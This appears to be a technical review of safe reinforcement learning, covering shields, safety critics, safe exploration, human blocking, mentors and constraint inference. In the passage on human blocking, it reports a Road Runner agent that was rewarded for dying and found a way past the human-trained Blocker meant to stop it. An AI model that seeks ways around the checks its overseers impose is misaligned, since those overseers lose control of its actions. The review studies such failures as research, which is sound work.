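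A higher level can also give each option a cost budget. *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning* (Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2023) does this for robots that are uncertain of their location. Its planner searches through sequences of hand-written options and tracks the remaining budget. After each step, it subtracts that step's expected cost and divides the rest by the discount factor, since later costs weigh less. It passes the result to the next option. If every option stays within the budget it receives, the whole plan stays within the original budget, even if the planner has had little time to search.

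In one of their problems, a robot on a line has to stop near position 0 but knows only that it is at 2, give or take 2. It can locate itself near a light at position 10, but it must not go above 12. Moving 10 units at once would take it past 12 half the time, far more than its budget of 0.1 allows. One option therefore accounts for this uncertainty as it approaches the light. The planner earned an average reward of 68.6 at a cost of 0.027, while two planners that searched over single actions earned 5.9 and −9.2.

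Discounted limits have a weakness in a task that never ends, because dividing by the discount factor makes an unused budget grow. With a factor of 0.99, the budget grows by about 1% per step. A budget of 0.1 falls therefore exceeds 1 after about 230 steps without a fall, and the limit then allows the planner to choose an option that is certain to drop the pole.

When options aren't guaranteed to stay within their budgets, Jamgochian and colleagues suggest a monitor that stops an option and replans if a violation is imminent. They point out that by then the robot may be in a state from which no safe plan exists.

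### Logic shields

A classical shield, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) replaces the model of how the environment changes with a short program of facts and rules. A fact such as "there is an obstacle in front" has a probability, such as 0.8, which may come from a neural network that reads the sensors. The rules define what counts as a crash, and an action is safe if no crash occurs. The program uses these facts and rules to calculate the probability that each action is safe in the current state.

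The shield then reweights the policy instead of blocking actions outright. If a robot's policy $\pi$ picks action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$, the shielded policy is

$$\pi^{+}(a\mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{b}P(\text{safe}\mid s,b)\,\pi(b\mid s)}$$

Suppose the policy drives forward 60% of the time and turns 40% of the time. With an obstacle probability of 0.8, driving forward is safe with probability 0.2, and turning is always safe. Multiplying each action's probability by its probability of being safe gives 0.12 for driving forward and 0.4 for turning, so the shielded robot drives forward 0.12 / 0.52, or about 23%, of the time.

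Such a shield normally checks only one step ahead. A car that accelerates towards a green light does nothing dangerous at that moment, but it may be unable to stop when the light turns red. The rules could also describe future steps, but the designer would then have to specify how the environment changes, and the calculation would take much more computation.

### Shielding a whole option

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, extend the logic shield from actions to options. They define the safety of an option as the probability that every step it takes is safe. If the option starts in state $s$ and runs for $T$ steps, this is

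$$P(\text{safe}\mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}P(\text{safe}\mid s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The product covers one run of the option, and the expected value averages over all the ways the run could go.

Small risks compound quickly in such a product. If each step is safe with probability 0.99, an option of 20 steps is safe with probability $0.99^{20}$, or about 0.82. A shield that checks single steps would barely distinguish this option from a perfectly safe one.

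Multiplying is correct only if the risks at different steps are independent, given the states and actions along the way. If the 1% reflects doubt about whether the brakes work at all, then either every step is safe or none is. The option is then safe with probability 0.99, and the product overstates the danger.

Calculating the expected value directly would require a model of the environment. The formula can be rewritten so that an agent can learn it from experience:

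$$P(\text{safe}\mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\big(\beta(s') + (1-\beta(s'))\,P(\text{safe}\mid s',o)\big)\Big]$$

After one step, the option either ends in $s'$, which adds no further risk, or continues, in which case we multiply by the safety of the remaining steps. The resulting equation has the same form as the equations for values, with multiplication in place of addition.

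The method learns a *safety critic*, an estimate of this probability for each state and option:

1. The agent takes a step while running an option.
2. The logic program supplies the probability that this step was safe.
3. The agent multiplies it by the bracket in the formula, using the critic's current estimate for $s'$.
4. The critic moves its estimate for the previous state towards the result.

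The shield then reweights options just as it reweighted actions. An option's safety doesn't depend on how the agent chooses between options, so the critic can learn from experience collected by any policy over options, before or during training.

Reweighting depends only on the options' relative safety, so it sets no minimum safety level. If the agent would otherwise choose equally between two options, it picks the safer one two-thirds of the time whether their safety values are 0.8 and 0.4 or 0.02 and 0.01. The safety estimate also covers only what happens until the option ends. An option that brings the robot unharmed to a place where every next option is dangerous has a safety of 1, so the designer still has to check where options end.

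### Two maps

Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent had four options, each of which drove it to the next intersection in one compass direction. It received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, and breaking a safety rule ended the episode. A coin flip at the start of each episode decided whether it was school time. If it was, pedestrians stood on the shortest route.

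The *Large Map* measures 43 by 43 cells and includes a military zone that is always forbidden, so the safe route is a long detour. The *Stochastic Map* is smaller and has no military zone, but at each step the agent has a 30% chance of repeating its previous move regardless of the move it chose, so it may fail to turn away from pedestrians in time.

Each method had ten training runs of 500,000 steps. The table shows how much option shielding reduced total violations during training.

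| Map | Compared with | Critic learned during training | Critic trained beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | options without a shield | 87% | near-zero violations |
| Large | options with a Lagrangian limit | 83% | near-zero violations |
| Stochastic | options with a Lagrangian limit | 80% | 99% |
| Stochastic | options with a penalty | 79% | 99% |
| Stochastic | single actions with a logic shield | 75% | 98% |

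The comparisons with other option-based methods are the most informative, because those agents had the same four options and differed only in how they handled safety. On the Large Map, the agents that used single actions never learned to reach the goal, so their low violation counts mean little.

In tuning runs there, the Lagrangian method struggled to both reach the goal and avoid violations. With the setting that Ascari and colleagues selected, it reached the goal but committed 773 violations on average. A stricter setting reduced violations to 206, but the agent never reached the goal. If the selected setting led to about as many violations in the main test, an 83% cut would still leave around 130.

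The near-zero results depend on a separate phase of data collection, in which the critic can learn that a step is dangerous only if the agent takes it. This is harmless in a simulator. The tests also used correct rules, noise-free sensors and hand-written options. It is still unknown how well the method copes with a faulty sensor or a badly designed option.

### Maintenance options that may never end

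Ascari and colleagues proved that if every option ends within some fixed number of steps $N$, their recursion has exactly one solution and repeated calculation reaches it. After $k$ rounds of calculation, the results from two different starting guesses can differ only to the extent that the option might still be running after $k$ steps. Every option has ended by step $N$, so the results agree after $N$ rounds.

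This assumption suits an option that drives to the next intersection, but it excludes an open-ended maintenance option. If *Balance* never drops the pole and is never interrupted, the recursion only requires the safety of each state to equal the average safety of the states that follow. A value of 1 everywhere satisfies this, and so does 0.5 everywhere. A critic that starts with 0.5 in every state, as the paper's table-based critic does, would therefore never learn that the option is perfectly safe. If each step has a 1% risk, the only solution is 0, because an endless product of 0.99s is 0. The shield would then never choose the option if any alternative had a safety above 0.

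Ordinary learning with options has a similar difficulty. The Q-learning update above happens only when an option ends, so an agent that starts a perfect *Balance*, which never ends, never updates that option's value. Sutton and colleagues note the same problem in learning to predict an option's results. They also describe *intra-option* methods, which update after every step and can learn about options the agent isn't running, if those options would have picked the same action.

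Average reward seems the natural score for options in a continuing task, and Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021), in *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options*, extend differential Q-learning to them. The agent has to account for how long each option takes. If an option collects a total reward $R$, has an estimated length of $L$ steps and ends in $S'$, the error is

$$\delta = R - L\bar R + \max_{o'}Q(S',o') - Q(S,O)$$

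where $\bar R$ is the estimated average reward per step. Suppose the robot can earn 10 by delivering laundry in 40 steps or 3 by wiping a table in 6, and both options bring it back to where it started. Wiping earns 0.5 per step, so $\bar R$ should be 0.5. At that rate, 40 steps of laundry cost 20 and bring in 10, while 6 steps of wiping cost 3 and bring in 3. The robot should keep wiping tables, although a delivery earns more in total.

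Long options can make this calculation unstable. If $\bar R$ is wrong by 0.1, the error over a 1,000-step option is 100. Wan and colleagues therefore divide each update by the option's estimated length, because dividing by the actual length of each run could lead the agent to the wrong solution. In a continuing version of the four rooms, where the agent had to keep returning to a goal 16 steps from the start, it reached a good reward rate sooner with access to the doorway options than with single moves alone. In another test, the agent made only random single moves, but an intra-option version of the algorithm still learned the values of the doorway options well enough to achieve the best possible rate with them.

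All these results assume a limit on how long an option may run, but some limits are stricter than others. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (Saha, Deb and colleagues, 2026) gives the first bounds on how fast such algorithms converge. If each update covers every state and option at once, the expected squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of updates. The bounds also apply to tasks that use reward machines. The table shows which versions of *Balance* each paper's assumption about duration allows.

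| Result | Assumption about an option's duration | Drops the pole with probability 1 in 1,000 per step | Never drops the pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascari and colleagues | it has a fixed maximum | excluded | excluded |
| Wan and colleagues | its average is finite | allowed | excluded |
| Saha and colleagues | the average of its square is finite | allowed | excluded |

So the better a maintenance option works, the less well it fits the theory. An option that never ends also creates a trap in a task that had none, because once it starts, the agent can't choose anything else. If one such option yields a reward of 1 per step and another yields 2, no single $\bar R$ is right for both, just as with the machine that could break for good. The two average-reward papers exclude such traps in the environment as well.

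A designer can avoid the problem with a timeout. *Balance* could run for at most 50 steps, after which the agent chooses again and will usually pick *Balance*. As at any time limit, the agent should still count the value of the state in which the option stopped. With +1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, 50 steps are worth 39.5, and the upright state at the end adds $0.99^{50} \times 100$, or 60.5. The total is 100, the same as if the option had run forever.

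However, a shield's estimate covers only the current run of the option, so it leaves out the risk after a timeout. If each step is safe with probability 0.99 and the option times out every 20 steps, the shield's estimate is 0.82 for every run, but the probability of staying safe through ten runs in a row is only 0.13.

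## Can an agent learn never to fail without failing?

The pretrained safety critic that Ascari and colleagues tested kept violations near zero, but only because an agent had taken the dangerous steps beforehand. An agent that learns by trial and error discovers which actions are dangerous by taking them. On a real machine, some errors lead into a *trap*, a state from which the agent can never recover its earlier prospects, and in a continuing task the agent cannot start over.

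*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to a choice called the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent with no other information can only guess, and if it guesses wrong, it can't go back and use what it learned. The learnability theorem for temporal logic assumes an easier setting, where the agent may reset and try again.

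### Why a thorough explorer ends up in a trap

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an agent cannot explore gently enough to survive and still learn to act well in the end, under a common definition of acting well.

An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if the gap between the discounted reward it can expect and the most that any policy could expect from the same position shrinks to zero over time. This must happen with probability 1 in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The standard is lenient about traps because the comparison starts from the agent's current position. An agent in a trap counts as optimal once it does as well as the trap allows.

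Asymptotic optimality is also demanding because it covers every computable environment. Suppose an agent has deliberately dropped its pole ten times and gained nothing. Some computable environment matches the real one exactly until the eleventh drop and then gives the maximum reward forever, so the agent's experience so far fits both. If the agent never drops the pole again, it falls short of optimal in the second environment, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to drop it again. The same argument applies to every later drop. Cohen and colleagues use the name "Try Everything" lemma for the result that the agent carries out every computable plan infinitely often, as long as the occasion for it keeps arising.

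Now suppose each drop has a 1% chance of snapping the hinge for good. The chance that the hinge survives 500 drops is $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7%, and it approaches zero as the drops continue. In general, if an agent keeps having a real chance of causing an event, the event will either happen or become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or, in the paper's term, "incapacitated".

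The proof assumes that the real environment doesn't offer near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that already had this would have no reason to look for something better. Even without this assumption, the three best-known asymptotically optimal agents try everything. A weaker standard, which requires the gap from optimal performance to vanish only on average over time, leads to nearly the same result.

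The theorem sets no time limit, so it doesn't show that an agent will come to harm within a useful lifetime. "Incapacitated" also covers some outcomes an owner might welcome. If someone replaces the hinge with an unbreakable one, the break becomes inaccessible, but the agent has lost nothing. Cohen and colleagues chose the word with more capable agents in mind, for which losing every means of self-destruction would mean losing most other abilities too.

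A designer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by dropping one of its premises. Most research rules out traps by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. This assumption holds in a simulator that can be reset. Cohen and colleagues warn that it may mislead designers of agents for dangerous environments, because an algorithm that relies on it doesn't account for the failures that matter.

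The other premise is optimality in every computable environment. An agent that maximises expected reward over possible environments, weighted by their probability, doesn't meet that standard and may stop exploring. In one example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown date, which may never come, and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second action is worth trying at the start. After a failed try at step 100, another try is worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stays with the safe action and may miss the higher reward. The agent also explores at the start, when it knows least, and in an environment with traps its first try can be fatal.

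That leaves the possibility of learning about danger from something other than failure.

### Starting from a region known to be safe

Suppose an engineer already has a controller that holds the pole within two degrees of vertical. The agent can start there and work outwards. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, do this in one unbroken run:

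1. The agent keeps a set of models of how the system moves, consisting of all those that fit the data so far.
2. It considers only plans that respect the safety limits and end in the known safe set under every one of these models.
3. Among them, it picks a plan that, under at least one model, passes through a state where the models disagree strongly.
4. It carries out the plan, measures what happens and discards the models that no longer fit.

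In step 3, the system either reaches the state in question or strays from the predicted path, and the discrepancy is informative. As the set of models shrinks, more plans pass the test in step 2. In the version that also maximises reward, the agent must remain able to return to the safe set after each excursion, but it doesn't have to return.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that the agent stays within its limits throughout with a probability chosen in advance, learns how the system moves to within a chosen tolerance in finite time, and then earns nearly the best possible reward. Noise limits how small that tolerance can be. They demonstrate the method on car racing and on a drone flying through aerodynamic disturbances.

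Requiring the agent to end in the safe set is different from having it brake at the last moment. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) stresses that an agent can't avoid violations by stopping just before an unsafe state, because by then a violation may already be unavoidable. Every policy the agent tries during learning, not just the final one, therefore has to be safe for all future time.

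Caution also puts some good policies out of reach. If a track has a gap that the cart can clear only at full speed, then stopping before the gap and jumping it at full speed are both safe, but the cart falls in at any speed in between. The guarantee covers only safe policies that the agent can reach through a continuous series of other safe policies, so the agent may never discover the jump.

Whether an agent can learn without failing depends on its starting region and the level of risk. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the agent always has a safe policy to choose, assuming it had one at the beginning. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) selects only trajectories that are very likely to be safe and to return to the start, but any small risk that remains builds up over many trajectories.

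### Rehearsing in a model, with a cautious policy as backup

A designer who can't map out a safe region may still have a cautious policy that is safe but performs poorly, for instance one trained in a simulator to allow for the simulator's errors. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) uses such a policy as a fallback. Before each action, the method adds the discounted cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes this action and then hands over to the cautious policy. If the sum is below the task's cost budget $d$, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over.

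Suppose the budget is 0.1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent has used 0.04 of the budget by step 50. Costs from then on are weighted by $0.99^{50}$, about 0.6. If the pessimistic estimate of a push's future cost is 0.08, the total comes to 0.088 and the push goes ahead. If the estimate is 0.12, the total would be 0.113, which exceeds the budget, so the agent falls back.

The agent tries riskier behavior inside a learned model of the world, where termination on failure doesn't require a real failure. An imagined run ends whenever the real agent would have had to fall back on the cautious policy, and the final reward is a low estimate of what that policy would have earned. The agent therefore learns to avoid needing the fallback where it can safely do better.

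Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent meets its budget in every training episode, and they tested the method on standard benchmarks and real hardware. The cautious policy must stay within the budget under every model the designer considers plausible, so the designer must know how far the simulator can be from reality. The agent still learns in episodes, with a reset after each. Like any such budget, this one limits only expected discounted cost, so the agent can stay within it and still fail.

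A simulator with free resets can also expose an agent to many varied failures. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) cites OmniReset, which generates starting situations as diverse as possible in simulation. Its policies then work on real robots without further training and retry when something goes wrong. Simulation helps least where people are involved. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues observe in *Trial without Error* (2017) that for many tasks nobody can simulate people accurately, and that safety matters most in these tasks.

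### Keeping a way back

An agent can also treat reversibility as a stand-in for safety. In *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), the agent learns a forward policy that does the task and a reset policy that returns the system to its starting condition. If the reset policy gets a reward of 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, its estimated value for an action is roughly the probability that the agent can still get back afterwards. When the forward policy proposes an action for which this value is below a threshold, the method cancels the action and the reset policy takes control. If several attempts to return fail, a person must do a "hard" reset.

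The number of hard resets is therefore the number of failures during training. When a simulated arm had to push a puck that it could knock out of reach, the method needed half as many hard resets as ordinary training and eventually earned as much reward. For a simulated cheetah running near a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many and ended with a much higher reward. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without making the agent take longer to solve the task.

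The method reduces hard resets but doesn't eliminate them, because the reset policy's estimates also come from experience. Early in training, it can't yet identify the states it can't return from. Eysenbach and colleagues train several estimates from different starting points and can cancel an action if any of them is too low. They expected this to prevent more hard resets but thought it might stop the agent from exploring properly.

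One of their experiments shows that an agent that maintains a condition too well may never learn to restore it. A robot had to swing a ball into a cup and keep it there. An agent trained in one continuous run, with no way to reset, never learned to catch the ball from below the cup. Once the ball was in the cup, the agent earned the maximum reward by holding still, so it got no more practice at catching. The agent with a reset policy kept taking the ball out and trying again.

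Later work has extended the time robots can practise alone. *Practice Is Not Free* describes a dexterous hand that trained for over 60 hours without human resets, on a set of tasks chosen so that each one left the hand ready for another. A system called PAINT learns to recognise irreversible states and requests human help only in those. This research mostly counts human interventions, but *Practice Is Not Free* argues that wear on the robot and its time should count too. Farrahi and Mahmood removed timed resets but kept the resets that follow a fall, because they consider learning to stand up again far harder, if not impossible, with the usual rewards.

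An agent can also do harm and still be able to return to its starting state. In the walking and running tasks, the reset reward is high when the robot stands upright, so a robot that knocked over a vase and then stood upright would still receive the full reward.

### A person who blocks the action

Saunders and colleagues put a human between the agent and its environment. The person watches every step and replaces any catastrophic action with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty for the attempt. A neural network, the "Blocker", learns from these decisions to imitate the person and eventually takes over.

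They tested this on three Atari games, treating one event in each as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting one's own barriers in *Space Invaders*, and losing a life on the first level in *Road Runner*. A person oversaw the first 4.5 hours of play. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With it, agents caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still played well. In *Road Runner*, the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, still about 100 deaths per million frames.

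In *Road Runner*, an agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by playing the second. This rewarded it for dying, so its random exploration amounted to a search for ways past the Blocker. After 16 million frames, it found that it could die by waiting in the top right corner of the screen for the pursuing coyote. That position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001. In *Pong*, by contrast, the Blocker stopped even an agent that earlier training had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

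A penalty without blocking did worse. In *Pong* the penalty exceeded anything the agent could gain from a catastrophe, yet the agent never stopped causing them. Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting. Once an agent avoids an action, it gets no fresh reminders of how bad the action is, and further learning can erode the lesson. They measured how often a trained *Pong* agent, still under the Blocker, attempted a catastrophe:

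| Does the agent keep learning? | How it picks actions | Attempts per 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| yes | at random, by its policy's probabilities | 1.2 |
| yes | always the likeliest | 7.9 |
| no | at random, by its policy's probabilities | 0.3 |
| no | always the likeliest | 0 |

An agent that goes on learning for as long as it runs would thus need the Blocker for as long as it runs.

The human cost follows from a simple formula:

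$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for each observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For *Pong* these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which multiply to about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days, because a safer agent attempts catastrophes less often. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms and ledges, Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would need at least a year.

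A person could also avert all three catastrophes just before they happened, but many failures can't be stopped that late. Someone watching a real pole would have to block the push that makes a fall unavoidable, several steps before the pole looks beyond saving, and at 50 steps per second nobody could react in time.

People still do much of this work in current robot training. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that existing systems generally rely on the operator to watch, decide when to step in and supply the correction. In its method, a second learning agent decides when to step in and supplies the correction, with the human as a backstop.

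### Asking a mentor

Watching every step takes a lot of a person's time, so it would be better if the agent could determine when to ask for help. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves all exploration to a mentor. It defers with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from watching. They prove that this probability falls to zero and that, in the limit, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor. They tested it in a grid world where about a fifth of the cells were permanent traps, with a mentor that avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on 6.7% of steps and outperformed both the mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents. However, only its exploration is safe, and it can still enter a trap while taking an action it wrongly estimates to be best.

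Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, set a stricter target. The amount by which the agent's total chance of catastrophe over $T$ steps exceeds the mentor's should shrink to zero as $T$ grows, and so should the share of steps on which the agent asks for help.

The first proof shows that this is impossible in general. In one example, the possible situations are divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and knowing the right action in one section reveals nothing about the others. The mentor is never at risk. An agent that asks the mentor 1,000 times learns about at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess carries little risk, but over a million steps the agent's chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

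The target becomes attainable if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough for a standard algorithm to learn, and if the mentor's advice carries over between similar situations. Under the second condition, called *local generalization*, using advice for one situation in another adds risk of at most a constant $L$ times the distance between them. The algorithm predicts what the mentor would do and occasionally asks the mentor, at random, to check. It also asks whenever the current situation is farther than a distance $\varepsilon$ from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the predicted action.

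The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues sharpens the analysis and extends it from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments with traps and no resets. It defines regret as the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and then act independently. An agent in Hell whose mentor went to Heaven has the worst possible regret, even though it still counts as asymptotically optimal.

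The bound follows in three steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. Let $n$ be the number of quantities that describe a situation.

- The agent asks on about $T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$ steps, after which it mispredicts the mentor only about $T^{\frac{1}{2n+2}}$ times.
- With $\varepsilon = T^{-\frac{1}{n+1}}$, each mistake adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk, so the total added risk is about $T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}}$.
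- A catastrophe can cost at most the reward of all $T$ steps, so the regret is about $T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$.

All three results depend on the factor $T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}}$, which gives the share of steps with a question, the added risk and the reward lost per step. For a cart and pole, $n$ is 4, so the factor is 0.25 after a million steps. It reaches 0.1 after ten billion steps, which is over six years at 50 steps per second, and 0.01 after about 60 billion years. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large, and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that earlier data would help, since the agent would no longer have to ask about every kind of situation.

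Local generalization is also harder to satisfy than it sounds. In the version with reward, it applies to an action's next state as well as its risk. A mentor balancing a pole pushes left in one state and right in an almost identical one, and the two pushes lead to different next states. The assumption therefore fails if the agent measures similarity by the four raw numbers that describe the state. The paper allows other descriptions that put such states far apart, but someone has to find one, and the agent needs a reliable measure of distance in it.

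### What has to be known in advance

| Approach | What people must supply | Failures while the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Growing a safe region (Prajapat and colleagues) | a safe starting set, the safety limits, bounds on the noise and on how irregular the motion can be | none, with a chosen high probability |
| Cautious fallback (Wendl and colleagues) | a policy that is safe under every plausible model, and resets | expected cost within budget in every episode, with high probability |
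| Learned reset policy (Eysenbach and colleagues) | a measure of being back at the start, and a person for hard resets | a half to a tenth of the usual hard resets in two tasks |
| Human blocking (Saunders and colleagues) | a person who recognises every catastrophe in time | none in two games, 1 per 10,000 frames in a third |
| Asking a mentor (Plaut and colleagues) | a safe mentor, a measure of similarity, the class of policies the mentor's belongs to | slightly more risk than the mentor's, over a long enough run |

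Each entry in the middle column addresses the Heaven or Hell problem by giving the agent information about an action it hasn't tried. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) classifies methods this way and identifies assumptions that are easy to miss. Methods with a safe fallback generally need a limit on how much harm one step can do, and many also need to know how large the fallback's safety margin is. If the supplied information is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds, and the agent may be unable to notice until it fails.

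Plaut and colleagues also suggest that an agent might learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, though their model doesn't cover this. Someone who survives serious food poisoning is more careful afterwards. Similarly, an agent whose pole tilts to 11 degrees and recovers could become more careful without ever dropping it, provided the agent already knows that a larger tilt is closer to a fall.

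## Can people's behaviour teach an agent what to maintain and what to avoid?

An agent can learn from a near miss only if it knows which failure it narrowly avoided. If nobody has specified that failure, the agent may still be able to infer it from how people behave.

If an expert balances the pole for 50 steps and it stays upright throughout, the recording fits F up (eventually upright), G up (always upright) and F G up (eventually upright for good). A longer recording of similar behaviour would also fit all three. The expert's behaviour is more informative where the goals would lead to different actions. An expert who lets go as soon as the pole is upright probably wanted only F up. One who drops the pole, swings it back up and keeps balancing it has violated G up but may still satisfy F G up.

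States the expert never visits are ambiguous too. If the cart never goes to the left end of the track, that end may be forbidden, useless or out of the way. Telling these apart requires information about what the expert could have gained by going there.

### Inferring what is forbidden

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from demonstrations. Many rewards fit any given behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Unknown constraints add to the ambiguity, since an expert may avoid a place because its reward is low or because it is forbidden. *Inverse constraint learning* therefore usually assumes the reward is known and looks for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations, according to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

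Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume an expert who favours high-reward paths but doesn't always take the best one. A permitted path $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ has probability

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all permitted paths. Forbidding a state removes paths from $Z$, which makes the remaining ones more likely. The method searches for constraints in four steps:

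1. Calculate how likely each path would be without any hidden constraint.
2. For each candidate constraint, add up the probabilities of the paths it would rule out. A candidate can be a state, an action or a feature of the environment.
3. Discard every candidate that would rule out a demonstrated path, and adopt the one with the highest total among the rest.
4. Recalculate and repeat, until a further constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and demonstrated paths.

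In a three-by-three grid, an expert starts at the left end of the middle row and has to reach the right end, with a reward of −1 per move. If we count only paths of at most four moves that visit no cell twice, the direct path through the centre takes two moves and has a probability of 55%. Six other paths take four moves and have a probability of 7.5% each. Suppose the expert takes the path around the top edge three times in a row.

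| Candidate | Probability of the paths it rules out |
|---|---|
| centre | 85% |
| bottom middle | 22% |
| bottom left or bottom right | 15% each |
| any top cell | discarded, because the expert went there |

The method forbids the centre. This leaves only the paths round the top and round the bottom, each with a probability of 50%, and makes the three demonstrations about 300 times as likely as before.

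The next round can wrongly forbid a bottom cell. Forbidding one would make the demonstrations another eight times as likely, but the expert may just be in the habit of going round the top. Scobee and Sastry measure the mismatch between predicted and demonstrated paths with KL divergence, and stop adding constraints when a new one would reduce it by too little. Forbidding the centre reduces it by 1.9 and forbidding a bottom cell by 0.69, so with the threshold of 0.1 that they chose for their own experiments, the method would make this mistake. A single demonstration round the bottom would prevent it.

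Their tests on a nine-by-nine grid showed the same pattern. False constraints became rarer with more demonstrations and with a higher threshold. The method also missed a real constraint, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom right corner, so the expert had no reason to move that way.

Scobee and Sastry then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. They learned the reward from walks through the same space when it was empty, then inferred which one-foot squares the walkers were avoiding. The method found the obstacle but missed some of its squares and wrongly marked three free ones.

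This version requires every demonstration to respect the constraint, because a single violation removes the correct candidate from the list. It is also exact only when the outcome of each action is certain. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends it to uncertain outcomes and also infers how much risk the expert tolerates. For continuous systems, *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) first converts the motion into a table. In tests on a pendulum, the constraints inferred from the table carried over well to the original system.

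### Failure and the point of no return

An agent can't learn from safe demonstrations to tell a failure from a state in which failure has become inevitable, because a competent expert enters neither. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under idealised conditions, the learned constraint covers everything outside the safe set, which includes every state from which failure is inevitable as well as the failures themselves.

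This is convenient for an agent that uses the same equipment as the expert, because these are the states a shield has to block. But the safe set depends on the equipment. Suppose the expert's cart has a weak motor and can't save a pole that is falling at 8 degrees. A constraint learned from that expert would also keep a stronger cart away from such states, even though the stronger cart could recover from them. In simulations by Qadri and colleagues, a car that turned and changed speed less sharply produced a larger forbidden region around the same obstacle. They suggest collecting demonstrations on several machines and forbidding only the states that every learned constraint forbids.

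### Does a constraint need its own learning method?

Later methods replace the list of candidates with a neural network. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does this, building on Scobee and Sastry's likelihood. Such methods typically train an agent under the current constraint, find where it goes that the expert doesn't, raise the cost there, and repeat. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* recovers limits that the expert meets on average per episode, like the budgets of a constrained Markov decision process.

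These methods nest searches for the cost, the multiplier that weighs cost against reward, and the policy. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the search for the multiplier is redundant if the cost network can represent every positive multiple of any cost it can represent. The network can then learn the cost at the right scale directly, which leaves ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with a known reward added.

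They tested this on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of part of their track. On average, the simple method broke the constraints less often than an established constrained method, and an improved version also earned more reward before the first violation. In a further test on one robot, 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations broke the constraint, and both the improved version and the constrained method still ended with almost no violations. Results varied widely between runs, and the constrained method used a different algorithm to train the policy than the other two. The experiments show that plain inverse reinforcement learning can compete with the constrained method, but not that it is better in general. The inverted pendulum, the task closest to pole balancing, remained one of the hardest.

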